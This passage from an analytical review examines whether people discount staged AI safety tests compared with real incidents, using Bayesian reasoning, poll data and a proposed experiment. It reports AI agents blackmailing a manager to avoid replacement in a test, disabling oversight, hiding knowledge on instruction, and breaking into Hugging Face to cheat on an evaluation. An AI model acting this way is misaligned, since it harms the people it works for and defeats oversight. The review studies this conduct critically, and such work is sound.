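These surveys took place within weeks of the films' release, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. Some researchers expect a story's influence to grow over time if readers forget that it was fiction, just as they can forget that a source was untrustworthy.

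### Hypothetical events and psychological distance

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, gives another reason why a staged event might have less force. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem far away. An event can seem far away because it is distant in time or space, happens to someone unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. Trope and Liberman call this last kind of distance hypotheticality.

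Someone who expects to give an AI agent access to her mailbox next week might think about which folders it could open, while someone who thinks she will probably never use one might think only about whether AI is trustworthy. If abstract thoughts produce weaker feelings, a danger that seems hypothetical should cause less alarm.

The evidence for this part of the theory is poor. In 2006 Wakslak and colleagues reported seven experiments in which people thought more abstractly about unlikely events than about likely ones. Calderon and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two of them, with 115 and 120 participants instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect in either. They also found that larger studies tended to produce smaller effects. They advised against treating likelihood as a kind of psychological distance until researchers have tested it further.

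Even if this effect were reliable, the theory would not fit the blackmail test neatly. The model's response had already happened, although the office was hypothetical. A reader could also think a similar threat quite likely in a real office, and then the danger would not be hypothetical in Trope and Liberman's sense.

### When it makes sense to discount a test

A reader who is unmoved by the blackmail test may be making a mistake or weighing the evidence well, depending on why they discount it.

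Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, meaning it would act against its users often enough to be a bad choice for an office. The odds are 1 to 9. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. A ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 9, or about 36%.

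| Chance of misbehavior in the test if the model is unsafe | Chance if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is unsafe after it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 5 | 36% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 10.2% |

In the last row, the test provokes misbehavior from almost any model, so a reader is right to barely change her mind, however disturbing the transcript is.

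Passing such a severe test would be more informative. An unsafe model would pass 1% of the time and a safe one 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so a pass would cut the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 3.6%. This holds only if the developer has not trained the model to pass that particular test.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the researchers found the scenario. Suppose a safe model would misbehave in 15% of possible scenarios and an unsafe one in 50%, with each result independent of the others. If the researchers choose one scenario in advance and the model misbehaves, the ratio is 0.50/0.15, or about 3.3, and the probability that the model is unsafe rises from 10% to 27%. If they try 20 scenarios and report only that the model misbehaved at least once, the probability stays at about 10%, because even a safe model has a 96% chance of misbehaving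 at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰).

Publishing the full count solves much of this problem. If the model misbehaved in 10 of the 20 scenarios, the ratio would be about 840 and the reader should be almost certain that the model was unsafe. One frightening transcript could appear in either report, so a reader needs to know how many scenarios the researchers tried.

The lack of victims, by contrast, is a poor reason to discount a staged test. Nobody is hurt in such a test whether the model is safe or not, so the lack of victims has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence about the model's safety. A reader who says "it was only a test" is being sensible if she means that almost any model would have failed in that scenario, but is closer to outcome bias if she means that nobody was hurt.

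Real incidents do not automatically deserve more weight than staged tests. A report of a real incident proves that the harm can happen outside a laboratory, which a staged test cannot do, but it reveals little about how often the harm happens. Even if a model did something harmful in only one of every 100 million tasks, a billion tasks would produce about ten incidents, and journalists who searched for one would almost certainly find it.

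### From 96% to a rate in ordinary use

To turn the 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 into an estimate for ordinary use, one would have to multiply it by how often a similar situation arises:

blackmail per task = share of tasks with such a situation × blackmail rate in that situation

This could happen only if an agent had access to private messages, faced a threat to its operation, had damaging information about the person responsible and could send an email without approval. Nobody knows how often these conditions occur together. The table shows what different guesses would mean if agents carried out 10 million office tasks a day.

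| How often the situation arises | Expected cases of blackmail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 960 a day |
| 1 in 1 million tasks | About 10 a day |
| 1 in 100 million tasks | About 1 every ten days |

The guesses differ by a factor of 10,000, while halving the blackmail rate in the scenario would only halve each result. Counting how often working agents face such situations would therefore help much more than measuring the 96% figure more precisely.

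The calculation also assumes that a model would act the same way in a real office as in a simulated one, and it leaves out other kinds of situations in which a model might blackmail someone.

### The case against contrived scenarios

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the research on AI scheming is too weak to show whether models scheme. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and they take the possibility of scheming seriously. They note that the blackmail result came from a fictional scenario.

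They compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers treated such anecdotes as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed videos he had recorded of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

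A scenario can prompt an AI model in much the same way. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave a model a goal such as making public transport more efficient and told it, "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs". When the model then learned that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. It may have been scheming or following an unusually forceful instruction.

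In the blackmail scenario, the mailbox contains one urgent threat and one damaging secret, which cues a reader to connect them. A language model trained on human stories may also connect them, in which case the test would partly measure how well the model recognizes a familiar plot.

Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to try. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This shows that the model could hide what it knew, but not that it would do so without being told.

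They want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid unjustified language about what models want or believe. Controls matter most for the likelihood ratio, because they show how often a model would do the same thing for a harmless reason. Language matters for the public, because a reader who is told that a model "wanted to survive" gets the researchers' or reporter's interpretation along with what the model did.

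### Replies from the people who build them

Lynch and colleagues, who ran the blackmail study, conceded much of this. They said that they had limited the model's options and placed several important facts unusually close together, and that they knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. They argued that the purpose of a stress test is to find failures before they hurt anyone. Such a test does not predict how often those failures will occur in ordinary use.

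They also ran a control in which the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, and reported no harmful behavior. This suggests that the secret in the mailbox was not enough by itself to cause harmful behavior. The threat may still have had its effect by completing a familiar plot, since removing it also makes the story less like a thriller.

In one version of the test, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. If the model had been playing along with a scenario it recognized as artificial, the rate should have been higher in the runs it identified as tests.

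The researchers did not randomly assign whether the model believed the situation was real, so whatever led it to write that it was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Summerfield and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Still, the result raises the possibility that an obviously artificial test makes a model look safer than it is.

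Summerfield and colleagues also accept several general reasons to expect misbehavior outside such tests. Training can reward a model for reaching a poorly specified goal by harmful means. The training data is full of people deceiving one another to gain money or power. Agents already set their own intermediate goals, such as downloading software to finish a coding task.

The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to dismiss all misbehavior in tests as a product of the script. The script for OpenAI's evaluation included no outside company, yet the agents broke into one to help them cheat. A reader who had thought there was a 10% chance that agents would cheat on a task and cause damage along the way should have raised that estimate a great deal in July 2026. The attack is much weaker evidence that agents will blackmail a manager to avoid a shutdown, so the estimate for blackmail should have risen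 much less.

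## Measured reactions to AI warnings and incidents

No published experiment appears to have given two groups the same account of AI misbehavior, telling one that it happened in a test and the other that it was real. The common claim about staged tests has therefore never been checked directly. But researchers have measured how people react to other messages about AI, and pollsters questioned Americans before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

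### Headlines about extinction

Some critics complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm it already does, such as spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks (catastrophes such as human extinction). Others read about present-day harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

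The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing such catastrophes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

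AI has not caused human extinction, so a danger can change beliefs a little without having harmed anyone. But the rating is hard to interpret because participants judged how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader who had only learned that a catastrophe was possible could give the same answer as one who now expected it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

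The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential risks distracts people from present-day harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks expected present-day harms to have somewhat less impact, but not in the third. People also considered present-day harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This doesn't show that real events move people more than hypothetical ones, because a biased hiring system and the end of humanity differ in much more than whether they have happened.

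### Victims in stories about AI

The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

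Every story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it more, by 0.06 on the study's measure (*p* = 0.016). This result gives some support to an effect that large studies of donations have mostly failed to find, and the study has the advantage of measuring concern about a risk rather than generosity. But the effect is small, and a single result at that level of significance needs to be replicated.

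Ward's team attributes the difference to vividness, because participants rated the stories about one victim as more vivid and a statistical model linked those ratings to concern. (A caption in the post reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.) The team did not vary vividness separately, so being more worried by a story may have led people to rate it as more vivid.

The most compelling story described someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. An invented victim had more effect than real ones, which seems to count against the claim that staged harm moves people less. However, nerve gas is also more frightening than a facial recognition error, and the researchers did not present the same story as both real and hypothetical.

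### "How they think" or "the mechanisms behind them"

Critics of research on AI scheming worry about language that attributes human thoughts and wishes to a model. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes what readers believe. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

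Participants read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and afterwards. The researchers kept the answers of 815 people who had passed a reading test, 718 of whom had read one of these versions. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last.

The articles were neutral explanations of technology, so the result may not apply to a report that a model "wanted to survive". Seven or eight pages is also very little reading compared with years of hearing chatbots described as if they were people. Still, replacing "decided" with "produced" in an article about the blackmail test would probably do little to calm its readers.

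The remaining 97 participants read excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophe. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to measure the strength of this evidence. Their participants' answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if readers' views had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was about 37.

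These comparisons had no control group. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the same questions in the same order. Some of the apparent loss of confidence could therefore be because the second set of questions was harder to answer optimistically. The questions about humans losing control of AI had the same weakness and gave no clear result, although the articles were about severe dangers from AI. So a frightening text can make people think worse of AI without clearly changing their view of a particular danger.

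### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much larger change in beliefs. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and answered audience questions. Before and after the event, the organizers asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

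Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The change looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, the researchers used the midpoint of each, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
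|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense if newcomers had the most to learn from the talk. But people described their familiarity only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known little beforehand. The "expert" row is also based on two people.

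The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question about extinction, the median answer was 5%. The study had no control group, Soares helped write it, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the person they had come to hear. The results are better evidence that an hour of argument can move a willing audience than of how the public would react to a news story.

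### Replacing a warning with an incident

The most direct evidence that a real incident adds something comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI safety. In late July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

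In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the change with a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that catastrophic risks needed a real example of harm to seem plausible.

That conclusion supports the common claim, but the evidence for it is weak. Engagious gives no figures and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August script also included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it had an argument about AI being dehumanizing in place of an unpopular one about AI making people stupid. Either change could have made the whole message more persuasive.

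The comparison was also between an incident, which describes events, and the opinions of three executives, which listeners had to take on trust. The blackmail test also describes events, so it might have worked as well as the attack, but nobody in the focus groups compared the two.

Participants in August mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, among others. The script invited these comparisons by mentioning Hollywood, but the answers also suggest that people can find an event frightening and believable while fitting it into a familiar film plot.

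Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that abstract warnings might fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and find nothing in an extinction story that relates to their own lives. The attack on Hugging Face gives people a concrete event to think about, but most people do not work at a company that hosts AI models, so the attack may still seem unrelated to their lives.

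### A belief that barely moved

In a six-day survey that ended on October 5, 2026, 62% of American registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humanity at risk. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, roughly the same share had said so in August 2025. This is the best-known national polling figure, and it might have changed after the summer of 2026 if reports of real AI misbehavior strongly affected the public.

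Reuters and the polling company Ipsos conducted both surveys. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that the 2025 survey questioned 4,446 adults and had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin is wider for registered voters, who were only part of the sample. Even with 3,500 voters in each survey, chance could easily produce a two-point difference, so there may still have been a small rise or fall.

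The surveys are even less useful for measuring the effect of the blackmail test. Anthropic published its study in June 2025, two months before the first survey, so the starting figure may already include any effect on voters. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes an earlier poll, from May 2023, which asked whether AI could threaten civilization. The report describes the respondents as Americans in general rather than voters. Although the questions and populations differ, the share of people who see AI as a possible threat to humanity has been close to 60% since before either event.

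Asking whether AI "could" get out of control probably misses some changes in opinion. A person who sees a 1% chance can already agree, and she would give the same answer if the attack on Hugging Face raised her estimate to 10%. The share who agree can rise only when people who had ruled out the danger accept that it is possible. Asking for a probability would capture much more of the change.

In the same month, an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll that asked a different question found that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two figures are very different but compatible, because many people may think a catastrophe is possible without considering the risk high.

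### Good or bad for society

Opinions about AI's overall effect might change faster in response to the news. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that this was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March.

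The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. A difference between two polls has a larger margin than either poll does, because both contain sampling error. If the August poll was the same size, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √[(0.39 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 1,277] ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The rise of three points could therefore be due to chance.

The August poll also came too late to be a "before" measurement for the Hugging Face attack, which became public in July. Between the August and September polls, outside researchers published their account of the attack, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Even a rise too large to be due to chance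 could have come from any of these events.

It is tempting to fill the gaps with other polls, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

| Date | Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | 47% | Under a third |
| September 2026 | Is AI having a positive or negative effect on society? | 39% | 11% |
| October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

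The first figure comes from Futurism's report on another part of the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey, and the last comes from the ABC poll. Attitudes seem to have improved since 2025 if the first row is compared with the second, but to have become much worse if it is compared with the third. Half of the September respondents were unsure or did not answer, whereas nearly everyone in October chose a side. Much of the difference between 39% and 57% probably comes from people who lean negative when they have to choose.

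### Other explanations for a flat line

The steady 62% fits the idea that reported incidents have little effect on beliefs, but several other explanations fit it too.

Many people may not have heard about the attack. Most participants in Engagious's August groups had not, although they may not represent the whole country. If 40% of voters followed the story and it persuaded one in 20 of them to change their answer, the national figure would rise by only two points, which a poll could easily miss. A national average may therefore barely change even when an incident has a considerable effect on the people who read about it.

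Opposing influences may also have canceled out. During the same months, people who build AI issued warnings about it, while President Donald Trump called such warnings a "hoax". In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If the attack alarmed some voters while the president reassured others, the overall figure could stay the same even if many people changed their minds. Comparing the parties' answers over time would help test this.

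People may have become more worried about a particular danger while their general view stayed the same. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, as OpenAI's agents had done, a larger share than for job losses (65%) or extinction. Before the attack, in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* and found that job loss was the most common fear (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%). This contrast is consistent with the attack having made hacking more prominent, but can't establish it because the surveys asked different questions.

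Other worries about AI make it harder to isolate the effect of any incident. A voter who has lost work to a chatbot may tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having heard of Hugging Face. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were already concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 53% feared AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 4,531 adults for that poll, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and finished more than a month before the attack. By October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

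### Belief, priority and policy

Support for action may change even when beliefs about the danger stay the same. In September, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down AI development would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing. A week later, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 points). In that poll, Boston 25 News reports, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

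These figures show strong support for action, but they don't show that it grew after the attack, because none has a matching figure from before it. Support was already high in 2025, when Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported 68% in favor of government regulation to ensure public safety. In October 2026, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, but the results aren't directly comparable because the 2025 question was about public safety.

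The focus groups suggest why people's support for AI policies need not follow their beliefs about AI risk. In the July round, Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a way to shut AI systems down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone can want an AI company to report break-ins for the same reason they want banks to report them. If support for such rules doesn't depend on believing in a catastrophe, a frightening incident would have less effect on that support.

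*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age British adults used generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk and gave them a more positive attitude toward the technology, as expected from the research on safe experience. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policies, a change that a poll only about AI would have missed.

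The ABC poll found a similar contrast between personal and general judgments. In it, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. This may be because people judge AI's effect on themselves mostly from experience and its effect on society mostly from descriptions. However, adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%. If they also use it the most, using it safely has not reassured them about its wider effects.

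Repeated surveys could separate some of these explanations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, with the same core questions and results broken down by how much people used AI. The first ran in February and March 2026 and the second from June 16 to July 19. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, so almost all of the second survey came before the news. A third survey with the same questions would be a better comparison than the polls from August and September, especially if it also measured who had heard of the attack.

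### The experiment nobody has run

To learn whether people would have reacted differently if the same event had been staged, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns which version each person reads, because even a perfect series of polls could not show this.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 scenarios based on publicly reported AI failures and showed them to 960 Americans. They asked people to imagine that each failure involved an invented chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of real products would not affect the answers. Everyone therefore read a hypothetical account. If half of the participants had read the same scenarios as news reports, the survey could have tested whether people react differently to failures presented as real.

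For the blackmail story, researchers could write four versions that differ in only two ways.

| | The secret gets out | Nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Real company** | An AI agent threatens a manager, then tells his colleagues about his affair | The agent writes the same messages, but an email filter stops them |
| **Simulated company** | The same events, with a fictional manager | The same events, with a fictional manager and a simulated filter |

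The model writes the same words in every version, so comparing the rows shows the effect of the event being real, and comparing the columns shows the effect of harm. The version with a real company and no harm is a near miss. If readers react to it as weakly as to the simulations, the lack of harm probably matters more to them than the word "test". If they react as strongly as to the exposed affair, the event being real matters more.

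A fifth group should read nothing about AI. Without it, if the other four groups reported equal concern, the researchers could not tell whether the four stories had raised concern equally or not at all.

Suppose 60% of the people who read one version say that AI agents are a serious danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% in another version, the researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group, or 7,350 in all. That total is smaller than the number of people who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. Testing whether the effect of having a victim is five points larger in a real company than in a simulated one would take about 2,900 people per version, because it requires comparing two differences.

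In estimating how often such situations arise in ordinary offices, a reader can sensibly give a real case more weight than a simulation. The researchers should therefore ask separately how likely the model would be to send the threat if it faced the same situation again, and how likely an office is to face that situation in the next year. If the staged label lowers only the second estimate, readers may be weighing the evidence well. If it lowers the first, they are probably discounting the model's behavior because nobody was hurt, or assuming that the model knew it was in a test. A further question could separate those two reasons.

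People should also say how worried they feel and which rules they would support, then answer the same questions again a month later. By then some may have forgotten that the story was staged, so the second survey should also ask whether they remember it as real.

Some participants would have to read a false news report, and the researchers would need to correct it before those participants left. A more honest version could use two true articles about the Hugging Face attack. One could open with agents trying to cheat on a test and the other with agents breaking into a business, and both would give the same facts further down. Because the articles would differ only in emphasis, the effect would probably be smaller than that of telling people the whole event was staged, and the experiment would need more participants to detect it.
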